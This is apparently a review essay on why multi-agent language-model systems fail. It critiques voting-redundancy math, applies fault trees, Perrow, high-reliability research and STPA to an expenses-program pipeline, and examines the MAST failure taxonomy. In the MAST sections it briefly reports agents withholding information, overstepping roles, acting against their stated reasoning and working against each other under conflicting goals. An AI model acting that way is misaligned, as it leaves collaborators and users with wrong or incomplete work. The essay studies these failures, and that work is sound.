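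These studies also measure how often models give the same wrong answer to a question, while the developer of the expenses system needs to know what share of the coder's bugs the reviewer will miss. Two models that give the same wrong answer won't necessarily overlook the same bug, since a reviewer sees the finished program and can run it. The overlap makes a shared misconception plausible, but the developer can't calculate the share of missed bugs from it. The developer can measure that share by testing the reviewer on a sample of the coder's own bugs instead of planted ones.

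### The Six Sigma Agent

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim for redundancy. They work at Lyzr, which sells agent software. Their system splits a task into small steps, has several agents carry out each step, and selects an answer from the largest group of matching outputs. The agents run on three cheap models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash. The paper reports that voting reduces errors from 50,000 to 3.4 per million steps, the target of the Six Sigma quality-control method.

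The claim rests on the binomial formula. If n agents (an odd number) err independently with probability p, the probability that most of them err is

P_ind = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of n. With p = 0.05, this gives about 1,160 errors per million for five agents. For 13 agents, it gives about 1 per million, not the 3.4 that the paper reports.

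Patel and colleagues describe tests on financial documents, customer support and contracts, but they state in an appendix that the error rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula". The headline result therefore seems to be a calculation, not a count of errors in actual use. Confirming such a low rate directly would require checking millions of steps.

Patel and colleagues assume that the agents' errors are independent because the agents use different random seeds and sampling settings, but their own measurements contradict this. They report an error correlation of 0.42, which falls to 0.18 when they vary the sampling temperature (which controls how random the outputs are) and to about 0.08 with models from different families.

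A correlation of 0.08 sounds harmless. To see what it does, Patel and colleagues assume that all the agents succeed or fail together with probability ρ and otherwise err independently. The error rate is then

(1 − ρ) × P_ind + ρ × p.

With ρ = 0.08 and p = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million. This is more than a thousand times the target, and adding agents does not reduce it. The paper concludes that the system could tolerate a correlation of 0.99, but this results from an algebra mistake in rearranging the formula. The correct limit for 13 agents is about 0.00005.

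It may be too pessimistic to assume that agents share all of their fate or none of it. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) instead models a hidden factor that makes a question harder or easier for all the models at once. It proves that a majority vote still has an error floor whenever the correlation is positive:

floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where α is the accuracy of each model, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the models' hidden scores. A correlation of 0.08 between errors at a 5% error rate corresponds to about 0.26 between hidden scores. The floor is then roughly 600 errors per million, far lower than 4,000 but still well over a hundred times the target.

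The stopping rule is supposed to call in more agents when a vote is close, but its published threshold accepts any answer with three of five votes. A wrong answer could therefore win 3–2 without triggering extra votes, even though the paper describes such splits as contested.

Voting may still be well worth doing. A fall from 50,000 errors per million to 4,000 would be a large gain, and fewer than the 10,000 that Patel and colleagues give for a single GPT-4o agent. But they acknowledge that voting can't correct a mistake all the agents share, and they saw it fail on ambiguous tasks and on tasks that needed specialist knowledge none of the agents had. More copies of the same agents won't help with these failures, because the copies share the cause.

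### What a fault tree leaves out

Loops are awkward to draw in a fault tree. The expenses reviewer can return a program several times, but Vesely and colleagues advise analysts to draw the tree as though nothing could be repaired. A developer could give every round its own events, but the rounds wouldn't be independent, because a reviewer that missed a bug once will probably miss it again. A repair can also introduce a new bug, as seems to have happened in ChatDev. Dynamic fault trees, a later extension, have gates for the order and timing of events. They make it easier to describe a sequence of revisions, but the developer still has to find out how likely each revision is to succeed.

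Basic events either happen or don't, but agents often produce work that is partly right. Vesely and colleagues had the same difficulty with a valve that opens only partway. A planner might mention refunds without explaining how the file marks them, and the coder might still guess correctly. The developer has to decide how vague a plan must be to count as an omission, and the planner's error rate depends on that decision.

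Some faults cause harm only in certain contexts. For example, the planner's omission matters only when the file contains refunds. The analyst can add the presence of refunds to the tree as another event under an AND gate. If 40% of files contained refunds and the planner omitted the condition in 5% of runs, the omission would cause a wrong total in 2% of runs.

Tasks that vary in difficulty are harder to deal with. Suppose that on the easier half of tasks, the coder writes a bug 5% of the time and the reviewer misses 10% of bugs, while on the harder half the rates are 35% and 50%. The averages are 20% and 30%, and multiplying them gives a predicted failure rate of 6%. But bugs actually get through in (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.35 × 0.50)/2 = 9% of runs, even though the agents share no misconception and err independently on each task.

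An agent's error rate is hard to estimate because it can change with the task, the prompt and the model version. Vesely and colleagues could look up failure rates for pumps and valves in published tables, and even then they expected only the order of magnitude to be right. That is far too coarse for a choice between 0.081 and 0.075. A developer can still repeat the calculation with a high and a low value for each rate, as the handbook recommends, and then focus testing on the rates that change the decision.

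Fault trees seem to have been used very little so far in studying language-model agents. Reid and colleagues recognise the common-cause problem, which they call "monoculture collapse": agents built on similar models share weaknesses. But fault trees are not among their tools for analysing risks, which are simulations, observational data, comparisons with baselines, deliberate attempts to make the system fail, and tests of what the agents can do.

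*JFTA-Bench* tests whether a language model can use a fault tree to diagnose equipment, not whether fault trees can explain why groups of agents fail. Wang and colleagues assembled 126 trees for complex equipment in fields such as power and aerospace, most of them drafted by language models and then checked by experts. They give a model one of these trees and have it question a simulated user, who answers vaguely and sometimes corrects an earlier answer. The model has to find every underlying fault and suggest the right repairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, succeeding in 53.76% of 3,130 cases.

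A fault tree also contains only the causes that the analyst thought of. Vesely and colleagues describe how, in an early battle of the American Civil War, General Beauregard sent an officer three messengers in turn, each with an updated order. No messenger failed to arrive, but they arrived in the wrong sequence, and the battle went worse as a result. An analyst can include such an event in a fault tree, but is unlikely to find it by going through the parts one by one and considering how each might break. Safety engineers have developed other methods for accidents of this kind, including STPA, which starts from how a system is controlled instead of from its parts.

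## Accidents in which no single part has failed

General Beauregard's messengers all delivered their orders, but the battle still went worse. Three groups of researchers have tried to explain such accidents, mostly by studying nuclear plants, aircraft and warships. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems have properties that make accidents inevitable. Researchers at Berkeley replied that some organisations run such systems for years with hardly any accidents. The engineer Nancy Leveson thinks both sides define their terms too loosely, and she treats accidents as failures of control. Cemri and colleagues draw on Perrow and the Berkeley researchers to argue that better models won't be enough to make groups of agents reliable.

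### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow developed his theory after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Four things went wrong there, according to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. More than half the reactor core melted. The rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident hadn't worked out what was happening.

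Perrow explains such accidents by two properties of a system. The first is complex interaction, in which parts can affect one another in ways that the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't easily see. Typical signs are feedback loops, connections that several parts share, and instruments that measure something only indirectly. The second is tight coupling, in which trouble spreads before anyone can stop it because the steps follow one another without delay, in a fixed order and with little slack.

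A system can have one property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. If it breaks, nobody can contain the damage, but everybody understands what happened. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find another teacher or reverse a bad decision. Nuclear plants have both. Perrow argues that in such a system, two or more small faults will eventually combine in a way that defeats the safeguards. He calls the result a normal accident because it follows from the nature of the system, even if it happens very rarely.

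Multi-agent systems vary on both counts. MetaGPT's sequence of roles resembles an assembly line, which is Perrow's example of a simple system. A peer discussion has many feedback loops, and agents that run on the same model share a connection that a diagram of their messages wouldn't show. The reviewer in the expenses system sees the plan instead of the user's request, so it has only indirect information about what the user asked for.

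Coupling depends largely on what the agents can do outside the conversation. If the expenses program prints a wrong total, the user can have the program fixed and run it again, so the coupling is fairly loose. If an agent sends payments straight to a bank, the user has no such chance to correct a mistake. A developer can loosen the coupling by holding each payment for an hour, without changing the model or any of the prompts.

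Perrow separates normal accidents from component failure accidents, which are far more common and which he considers preventable. The entry does not class even the Challenger, Chernobyl, Bhopal and Exxon Valdez disasters as normal accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. Perrow's theory therefore covers only a small share of accidents, even among famous ones.

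### Organisations that avoid accidents

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) started from the prevailing view that most organisations doing complex, hazardous work under time pressure would eventually fail spectacularly. They and their colleagues looked for organisations that had not failed this way. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they studied flight operations on US aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California.

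An organisation counted as high-reliability only if it had had many chances to fail catastrophically and had not done so. *The beginnings of HRO research* explains that the researchers judged this by relative measures, such as the number of collisions for a given number of aircraft movements, rather than by absolute safety.

Roberts lists several practices that these organisations shared. Decisions followed the hierarchy in routine work, but in an emergency they passed to whoever knew most. Managers watched decisions made lower down and stepped in only when they saw something about to go wrong. Staff trained continuously. Safety-critical information travelled through several channels, and a nuclear-powered carrier had twenty different communication devices. On the carriers, one crew member also watched another at work.

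Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld later described the common attitude behind these practices under five headings. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarises them for AI researchers:

- Preoccupation with failure: staff study near misses, and treat a long run without failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough.
- Reluctance to simplify: the organisation employs people with different kinds of expertise, so that someone can question the obvious explanation.
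- Sensitivity to operations: a small group always keeps track of what the whole system is doing.
- Commitment to resilience: teams practise improvising when something unexpected happens.
- Flexible structure: anyone can raise an alarm and halt the work.

The expenses system has almost none of this. Only the reviewer can hold up the work, and it can't consult the user. A developer applying the last heading might let the coder stop the run and check with the planner that the plan covers everything the user wanted. These changes are architectural, though the coder's model would have to be good enough to do this at the right times.

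### The dispute between the two schools

Perrow saw a dilemma in running systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because only the people at the top can see the whole system and there is no time to consult. But when a system is also complex, only the people closest to a small fault can make sense of it, so they need control too. Perrow doubted that an organisation could have both. A system with an orchestrator has a similar problem, because the orchestrator often receives only summaries while the workers have the details.

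High-reliability researchers answer that the organisations they studied did have both. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes the solution as combining central goals and culture with local decisions. People who share priorities can safely act without waiting for orders. In a group of agents, those priorities would have to come from the prompts or training.

The two schools also disagree about redundancy. Roberts and her colleagues count backups and cross-checks among the practices that keep organisations safe. Perrow thinks they add complexity and so create new ways to fail. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with accidents and near misses involving US nuclear weapons. He reached a view of redundancy similar to Perrow's and, according to *Accidents, Normal*, found the high-reliability theory inadequate.

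In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues reply that the near misses Sagan describes can support either side, because they may show that the military was lucky or that its defences worked well. A crash seems to confirm Perrow's theory, while a falling number of crashes seems to confirm high reliability theory. Perrow can also answer that normal accidents are rare by definition, so a good safety record is weak evidence against his theory.

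Perrow charts whole industries by complexity and coupling, but their positions don't match the accident records. Commercial aviation is in the dangerous corner, where systems are complex and tightly coupled, yet it has very few accidents. Mining ranks much lower and has historically been very dangerous. Perrow acknowledged that he might have judged a system's complexity and coupling partly by how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

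The high-reliability research has a different weakness. Roberts concedes that in most studies, researchers start by picking organisations they already think are reliable. Without comparing these with organisations that followed the same practices and still had accidents, researchers can't tell whether the practices made the organisations reliable.

Leveson and colleagues suspect that the design often prevented accidents. The designers of air traffic control deliberately made it loosely coupled by dividing the airspace into sectors, limiting the handovers between them, and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The aircraft carriers also had slack when researchers studied them, because in peacetime crews could delay or divert a landing.

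If that is right, an analyst can't judge how risky a system is from its culture or type of industry. Two nuclear plants can differ in complexity and coupling, and so can two multi-agent systems. An analyst would therefore learn little about any one design from the number of accidents attributed to multi-agent systems as a class. They would need to know how many ways the design's agents can affect one another and how long a mistake takes to cause harm.

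### Accidents as inadequate control

Leveson's theory starts from the difference between reliability and safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires. A system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable harm, and it can be unsafe even when all its parts are reliable.

One of her standard examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the landing legs had probably produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, and that the software had treated it as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The false signal was normal for legs of that kind and the software responded to it as specified, so the mistake was in how the designers had combined the two.

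On this view, an accident happens when the control that should keep a system within safe limits is inadequate. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a department, sends commands to the process below it and receives feedback. It also keeps a picture of the process's state, which Leveson calls a process model. Many accidents happen because the process model is wrong. In the expenses run, for example, the reviewer approved a program that it wrongly took to be finished.

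This also changes what counts as a good repair. Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow that redundancy has limits. The managers who launched the space shuttle Challenger relied partly on a backup seal, but the first seal's failure caused the backup to fail too. But they reject his claim that safety measures always add complexity. Removing a hazard is usually cheaper and more effective than adding a backup. In the expenses system, a developer could send the user's request to every agent instead of adding a second reviewer that also sees only the plan.

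### STPA and the reviewer's approval

Leveson turned the theory into a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It has four steps, which are easy to apply to the reviewer's decision to approve a program.

In the first step, the analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss in the expenses system is that the user pays or claims the wrong amount. Another is that the user wastes time and money on a run that produces nothing. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. Here the hazards are:

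- H1: the system delivers a program that doesn't do what the user asked.
- H2: the system holds back a program that is ready.

H1 may not cause a loss every time, but the analyst treats it as a hazard because the system cannot control which files the user has.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get. The user controls the planner through the request. The planner controls the coder through the plan, and the reviewer controls the coder through its comments. The reviewer also controls delivery, because the system delivers the program when the reviewer approves it. As feedback, the reviewer receives the program and the results of running it. The diagram has no arrow from the user to the reviewer, and the only feedback to the user is the finished program.

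In the third step, the analyst asks how each control action could be unsafe. Leveson distinguishes four kinds of unsafe control action.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example for "approve" | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it when the system needs it | The reviewer keeps asking for changes to a correct program | H2 |
| The controller gives it when it causes a hazard | The reviewer approves a program that counts refunded expenses | H1 |
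| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The reviewer approves a repaired program before running it again | H1 |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The approval stays valid after the coder changes the program again | H1 |

The last kind normally applies to actions that take time, such as braking. An approval message is almost instantaneous, but the permission it gives may last. If the software delivers whatever version is current, an approval of one version can release another that nobody has checked. An analyst can turn each entry in the table into a rule, such as "the reviewer must not approve a version that it hasn't run".

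The fourth step is to look for loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could happen. Suppose the reviewer approves a program that counts refunded expenses. The simplest explanation is that the reviewer never received the request, so it couldn't have known about refunds. It may instead have received the request but tested the program on a made-up file without any refunds. Or its prompt may have told it to judge the program against the plan, even where the plan differs from the request. These problems can be repaired in the architecture by adding a message route, testing on the user's own file, or changing the prompt, respectively.

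The reviewer might also have overlooked the condition despite having the request, a suitable test file and a clear prompt, in which case a better model may fix the problem. A failure can occur after the decision too. The reviewer could correctly reject the program, and the software could then read a phrase in the reviewer's comments as an approval. A stronger model wouldn't fix the software, though it might happen to choose different words.

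All of these scenarios can occur without any part failing. Even in the original run, the prompt asked the planner for a short plan without saying what to leave out, so whether the planner met its specification depends on how one reads the prompt. Under STPA, the analyst can give the reviewer the request without first settling that question.

An out-of-date approval is easier to notice with STPA than with a fault tree, because STPA requires the analyst to consider the timing of every action. But STPA gives no probabilities, so a developer who has found five scenarios still has to run the model test and the architecture test to find out which one causes most of the wrong totals.

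The method is also harder to apply when it isn't clear who controls whom. Ten agents in an open discussion form 90 ordered pairs in which one could instruct the other. Checking one kind of instruction in four ways for each pair would produce 360 entries. An analyst would have to group the agents by role first, and would then miss any problem that arises only between two particular agents.

### The argument from human organisations

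Cemri and colleagues use the research on organisations to support a prediction about models. Their taxonomy of failures, MAST, has 14 failure modes, and they consider the objection that these are just the weaknesses of present-day models. They answer that improvements in the models "will be insufficient to address the full MAST". They call this a conjecture. Spelled out, with the comparison on which it depends, their argument has four premises:

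1. Organisations of capable people can fail catastrophically if their structure is flawed.
2. Good organisational design can prevent such failures.
3. A multi-agent system is like a human organisation in the relevant respects.
4. Many of the failures in the traces come from organisation and coordination, and not from the limits of individual agents.

They conclude that better models alone won't remove every failure mode, and that developers also need to understand how to organise agents.

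Cemri and colleagues cite Perrow for the first premise. The premise is hard to deny, but Perrow's normal accidents are a poor match for the failures they studied. Normal accidents are rare events in systems that nearly always work, whereas the agent systems failed often, even on simple tasks such as writing a noughts-and-crosses game. Failures this frequent look more like Perrow's component failures, which he thinks are preventable. More capable agents would presumably prevent some of them.

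The second premise comes from high-reliability research, which began as a reply to Perrow. An argument can use both if it claims only that structure affects how often capable people fail. But the organisations in this research trained their staff constantly, so their record is evidence for the value of both skilled people and good structure. It gives little reason to expect that one could substitute for the other.

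For the fourth premise, the first version of the paper, from March 2025, directly compares two failure modes with characteristics of high-reliability organisations. Cemri and colleagues take eight such characteristics from a 1989 paper by Karlene Roberts and Denise Rousseau. In their comparison, an agent that oversteps its role violates "extreme hierarchical differentiation", a strict separation of ranks and duties, and an agent that fails to ask for clarification undermines "deference to expertise". They say these matches validate the taxonomy.

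Two matches out of 14 modes are weak support. With eight characteristics this broad, some matches were likely to occur by chance, and the comparison doesn't show that systems with more of the characteristics fail less. The first match is also doubtful, because in the organisations Roberts studied, knowledge matters more than rank in an emergency. An agent that oversteps its role because it has noticed a serious error would be doing the right thing.

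The match also concerns a very rare problem, agents disobeying their roles. In the April 2025 version, Cemri and colleagues attribute 0.5% of the failures they found to this problem and 11.65% to agents not asking for clarification. The main text of that version no longer includes the mapping, though it keeps the general argument.

Cemri and colleagues have better evidence from ChatDev. Their repairs raised its success rate without changing the model, so some failures passed the architecture test described earlier. But the repairs don't show what a stronger model would have done in the unrepaired system. The section headed "The Primacy of System Design" in the April version claims more than these repairs can establish.

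The conjecture is modest, because a single failure mode that survived every improvement in the models would make it true. The example of the expenses reviewer suggests looking for one among failures where an agent lacks information it needs, since no model can use information that it never receives. This reason doesn't depend on any comparison with people. Only experiments with stronger models can show how many of the 14 modes would survive.

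### How agents differ from people

The third premise, that groups of agents are like organisations of people, is the weakest. The most obvious difference is that every agent may run on the same model. High-reliability organisations hire people with different backgrounds so that they will interpret events differently. A second sailor watching the first is useful because the two are unlikely to misunderstand the same thing at the same time. Agents with the same weights may well make the same error, like the coder and reviewer that were both wrong about dates. Dietterich therefore recommends building AI systems from several different models.

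Shared weights also mean that every agent changes at once when the developer updates the model. A ship's crew, by contrast, changes gradually, and those who stay teach the newcomers. Reid and colleagues warn that an update can fundamentally change how the whole system behaves, and advise retesting any updated agent.

Agents don't normally accumulate experience either. If the reviewer catches a crash today, it will have no record of the crash tomorrow unless the developer saves a note and supplies it to the next run. Developers therefore have to take on practices such as studying near misses. This fits Dietterich's view that the whole organisation, people and machines together, must be made reliable, and fits less well with treating the agents alone as an organisation.

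Agents also bear no consequences. Rochlin and colleagues open with an aircraft carrier captain who says that a hundred things beyond his control could "go wrong and wreck my career". An agent has no career to lose and has no equivalent of his fear of an accident during a run. Developers can penalise bad results during training, but that affects the model's later behaviour and doesn't give the agent a stake in the current task.

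This last difference may sometimes help. Sagan found that the interests of rival groups, pressure to produce and "macho" attitudes kept the US nuclear forces from learning from their accidents. Agents have no promotions to protect, and their reasons to hide a mistake are less obvious. They can still work against each other if their instructions give them different goals, as the discounting and reordering agents did in the online shop.

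Some direct evidence suggests that agents don't use expertise as people do. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* tested self-organising teams of language-model agents and compared each team with its best member. Human teams can match their best member, but these teams consistently fell short, by up to 41.1% on machine-learning benchmarks. Telling the agents who the expert was didn't solve the problem. They tended to compromise between expert and non-expert opinions, more so in larger teams, although this also made them more robust against adversaries.

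Getting agents to defer to expertise would therefore probably take more than an instruction in their prompts. The software could give the expert agent the final decision, which would be an architectural repair. Training the model to give more weight to better-informed colleagues might also solve the problem. The human comparison suggests a useful goal, but it doesn't show which repair would work.

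Reid and colleagues make more limited use of the comparison. Their report for the Gradient Institute, which the Australian government supported, advises organisations that control all the agents in a system. They name six main failure modes: errors that spread, failed communication, shared weaknesses, groupthink, wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or intends, and separate goals that add up to a bad result.

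They think that such failures often mirror those of human teams, but can be more common among agents because they think differently from people. Combining agents can also make an existing weakness more or less frequent, or produce a failure that no single agent could have. Most of the six involve agents "failing incompetently". Only the conflict of goals involves agents that achieve their aims and still cause harm.

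That emphasis suggests that better models could help more than Cemri and colleagues' conjecture might imply. A more capable model may correctly judge what another agent knows when a weaker one would not. But Reid and colleagues offer guidance on identifying and analysing risks, and their list doesn't show how often each failure happens or whether it would persist with a different model. They recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually exposing the system to situations where it could do harm.

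*Accidents, Normal* criticises investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident and blame them without checking the plants that had both and ran safely. Developers can make this check by keeping the traces of successful runs as well as failed ones and counting how often A and B occur in each. They can also remove B and run the task another hundred times, whereas nobody can rerun Three Mile Island without the faulty safety device. To count A and B, developers need labels that different readers would apply to a trace in the same way.

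## Classifying failures from execution records

Cemri and colleagues built MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes, to label failures in execution records. Most researchers who have since classified agent failures compare their work with MAST, and some writers cite it as evidence that system design causes more failures than models do. Whether it can support that claim depends on how Cemri and colleagues made the labels and what each label records.

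### From 150 traces to 14 labels

The researchers used grounded theory, a method from sociology in which people form categories as they read their material instead of starting with preset ones. They read more than 150 traces from five systems: ChatDev, MetaGPT, AG2, HyperAgent and AppWorld. In HyperAgent, a planner directs agents that search, edit and run code. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one service, such as Gmail or Spotify. The readers described every misstep they noticed, compared it with earlier ones, and stopped when further traces produced nothing new. Each reader spent more than 20 hours on this.

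That was probably enough to find the common kinds of failure but not all the rare ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured how many traces it takes to find the different kinds, using 3,211 failed runs and a taxonomy with 26 detailed labels. Samples of 50 traces contained every broad group of failures but only 80.8% of the detailed labels. It took 2,000 traces to reach 99.2%.

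Three of MAST's annotators then labelled the same five traces separately, marking each failure mode as present or absent. They agreed poorly, with a κ of 0.24. After discussing the differences, they rewrote definitions, merged some modes and split others. On five new traces κ rose to 0.92, and on a third set of five it was 0.84. The published figure of 0.88 is the average of the last two rounds.

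### What κ measures

Cohen's κ (kappa) measures how far two readers agree beyond what luck would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each handed out labels at random while keeping the same overall mix of yes and no. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than luck.

The correction for chance agreement can be large. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two readers gave the same answer to a yes-or-no question on 31 of 40 traces (77.5%), but κ was 0.28. That implies chance agreement (pₑ) of about 69%, roughly what would result if both readers answered "yes" four times out of five. Another pair agreed on 27 of the 40 traces with a κ of −0.18, which is slightly worse than chance.

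MAST needs κ's correction for chance agreement because most failure modes are absent from most traces. Two readers who marked every mode "absent" would always agree without recognising any failures. But κ is uninformative when nearly all the labels are the same, so ten traces can't show how well people recognise a mode that occurs in one trace in fifty.

Reading traces is slow, so Cemri and colleagues used o1, an OpenAI model, to label them, giving it the definitions and some examples. It matched the human labels on 94% of decisions, with a κ of 0.77. Without the examples, κ was 0.58. These scores come from the third round's five traces, or only 70 decisions (5 traces × 14 modes). The model found 77% of the failure modes that the humans had marked, and the humans had also marked 83% of those it marked.

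An annotator this good can still badly miscount a rare failure mode. Suppose a mode occurs in 10 of 1,000 runs, and the annotator finds 77% of the real cases but also wrongly marks 2% of the other runs. It will mark about 28 runs, about 20 of them wrongly.

In the version presented at NeurIPS in late 2025, the researchers applied the o1 annotator to 1,642 traces from seven systems. The two additions were OpenManus and Magentic-One, both general-purpose assistants. Human readers had already labelled traces from these two without changing the taxonomy and agreed with a κ of 0.79, which is good evidence that the definitions work on systems other than those used to develop them. The failure rates of 41% to 86.7% cover six of the seven systems. AG2 had the lowest rate and AppWorld the highest, but they ran on different benchmarks, so the gap doesn't show that AG2 is the better system.

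Other researchers have found agreement harder to reach. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) merged MAST's most common patterns into four categories and trained its annotators on worked examples. Three of them independently chose each run's main category, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.62 (a measure of agreement that allows for more than two annotators). In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a human and an automatic annotator chose the same main failure mode in 35 of 40 runs. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that automatic judges can agree that a run failed but disagree about the type of failure.

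### The 14 failure modes

The table gives each mode's share of all assigned labels, which differs from its share of failed runs because one run can have several labels.

| Failure mode | What happens | April 2025 | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|---|
| *System design issues* | | 41.77% | 44.2% |
| 1.1 Disobey task specification | An agent breaks a requirement of the task | 10.98% | 11.8% |
| 1.2 Disobey role specification | An agent oversteps or neglects its role | 0.50% | 1.5% |
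| 1.3 Step repetition | Agents needlessly redo finished steps | 17.14% | 15.7% |
| 1.4 Loss of conversation history | Recent messages drop out and the work reverts to an earlier state | 3.33% | 2.8% |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | Agents don't recognise that they should stop | 9.82% | 12.4% |
| *Inter-agent misalignment* | | 36.94% | 32.3% |
| 2.1 Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without reason | 2.33% | 2.2% |
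| 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | An agent guesses when information is unclear or missing | 11.65% | 6.8% |
| 2.3 Task derailment | Agents drift away from the objective | 7.15% | 7.4% |
| 2.4 Information withholding | An agent keeps back something that others need | 1.66% | 0.85% |
| 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another has told it | 0.17% | 1.9% |
| 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent acts against its own stated reasoning | 13.98% | 13.2% |
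| *Task verification* | | 21.30% | 23.5% |
| 3.1 Premature termination | The run ends before the work is complete | 7.82% | 6.2% |
| 3.2 No or incomplete verification | Agents skip all or part of the checking | 6.82% | 8.2% |
| 3.3 Incorrect verification | A check takes place but reaches the wrong verdict | 6.66% | 9.1% |

The April version called the first category "specification issues". The new name makes the category sound more like a finding about causes, although its five modes are the same.

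### Two runs in AppWorld

Applying the labels takes judgement even in a short exchange. In the failed phone login mentioned earlier, the supervisor tells the phone agent to log in and gives it an email address as the username, along with a password. The phone agent looks up the documentation, which describes the username as the account's phone number. It tries the email address anyway, and the service rejects it. The phone agent then tells the supervisor that the credentials are wrong and asks for the correct ones, but doesn't mention that the username should be a phone number.

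Cemri and colleagues use this run to illustrate information withholding (2.4). They also note that the supervisor didn't ask for clarification (2.2). Another reader might choose reasoning-action mismatch (2.6), since the phone agent had just read what a username should be and then used something else, though it never stated its reasoning about the format. All three labels describe the same few messages, and none is enough to determine whether to change the model or the message format.

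The second run gets no label. The orchestrator and the Spotify agent took ten rounds of messages to fetch the first ten songs of a playlist, one song per round, although the agent could have fetched all ten in a single action. Step repetition doesn't quite fit, because each round fetched a new song. Cemri and colleagues deliberately left inefficiency out of MAST to focus on whether systems complete their tasks correctly, so a MAST report would not show developers this run's excess cost. They acknowledge that such detours can multiply cost by ten or more.

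### Why the shares moved

The share of "fail to ask for clarification" fell from 11.65% in the April paper to 6.8% in the NeurIPS version, and it dropped out of the top three. The share of information withholding halved, while that of ignored input rose elevenfold from almost zero. The April paper also contains a diagram of the method, apparently left over from an earlier draft, that gives different figures. In the diagram, task verification accounts for 31.41% of the labels instead of 21.30%, and failing to ask for clarification accounts for 2.09% instead of 11.65%.

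The failure shares changed between drafts because the later version covers more runs and a different mix of systems, and each system tends to fail in its own ways. AppWorld often stopped too early, while OpenManus often repeated steps. Four systems (AG2, MetaGPT, ChatDev and Magentic-One) account for 1,552 of the 1,642 traces, so the published shares mostly describe how those four fail on the tasks the researchers gave them. A public copy of the labels, Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, holds only 1,242 traces, so anyone who recalculates the shares from it may get different figures.

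Shares also have to add up to 100%, so eliminating one type of failure raises the shares of the others. If developers eliminated step repetition and nothing else changed, the share of "unaware of termination conditions" would rise from 12.4% to 14.7%. Someone comparing the two percentages might think the repair had made agents worse at stopping. Counting affected runs per hundred would avoid this.

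Some later papers still treat the shares as fixed. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the April figures as MAST's results, more than half a year after the NeurIPS version appeared. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) presents a diagram as showing how common each mode was in its own runs, but the percentages match the NeurIPS figures, so they were probably copied with the diagram. By contrast, *Maat* (2026), which proposes automatic checks on messages between agents, omits the frequencies of individual modes because they differ between revisions.

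### Missteps in runs that succeed

Successful runs also contain missteps, as the MetaGPT figures showed earlier. Cemri and colleagues treated the failure modes that appeared only in failed runs as fatal, but their percentages suggest that each of these modes occurred just once or twice in about 30 runs per system, which is too few to rule out chance. If 18 of 30 runs failed and a harmless misstep occurred in two of the 30, there would be a 35% chance that both were failed runs.

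*MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) uses much more data, combining 1,048 of MAST's traces with 780 from web-search and research agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked local errors that did not by themselves decide the outcome. Of the 258 successful runs, 54.3% had at least one such error, compared with 75.2% of the 1,570 failed runs. The gap is smaller than one might expect, and part of it reflects the mix of systems, since HyperAgent contributed 223 failed runs and no successful ones.

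The labels seem fairly precise but incomplete. Two people checked a sample of 73 labels, and both accepted 64. Between them they also found 21 errors the model had missed, though both found only five of these. The true share of successful runs with an error is therefore probably above 54%.

Agents often recovered from an error themselves, by correcting it (20.3% of errors) or finding a way around it (14.3%). In one AG2 run, the assistant's algebra led to an impossible equation, so the assistant wrote a program to search for the answer and got it right. Other workers repaired only 1.4% of errors, and an orchestrator stepped in for 9.8%. Another 17.6% of errors were never fixed, but 51 of those were in runs that still succeeded.

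An error may lower a run's chance of success without making failure certain. Huang and colleagues restarted runs from the point of an error, once with the original step and once with a corrected step written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. For failed MetaGPT runs on a multiple-choice knowledge test, the correction raised the success rate from 1.0% to 47.2%. For failed AG2 runs on grade-school maths, 42.1% succeeded when restarted without the correction and 49.4% succeeded with it, a difference that could be due to chance. For a research system called MrlX, the correction brought no detectable benefit.

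But the large gains don't all come from removing the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrected step, and the agents mostly ran on weaker models, so the correction also gave them one turn from a stronger model. On a multiple-choice question, one good turn may supply the answer. Inserting an equally long step by Gemini 3.1 Pro at a point without an error would have helped to separate the two effects.

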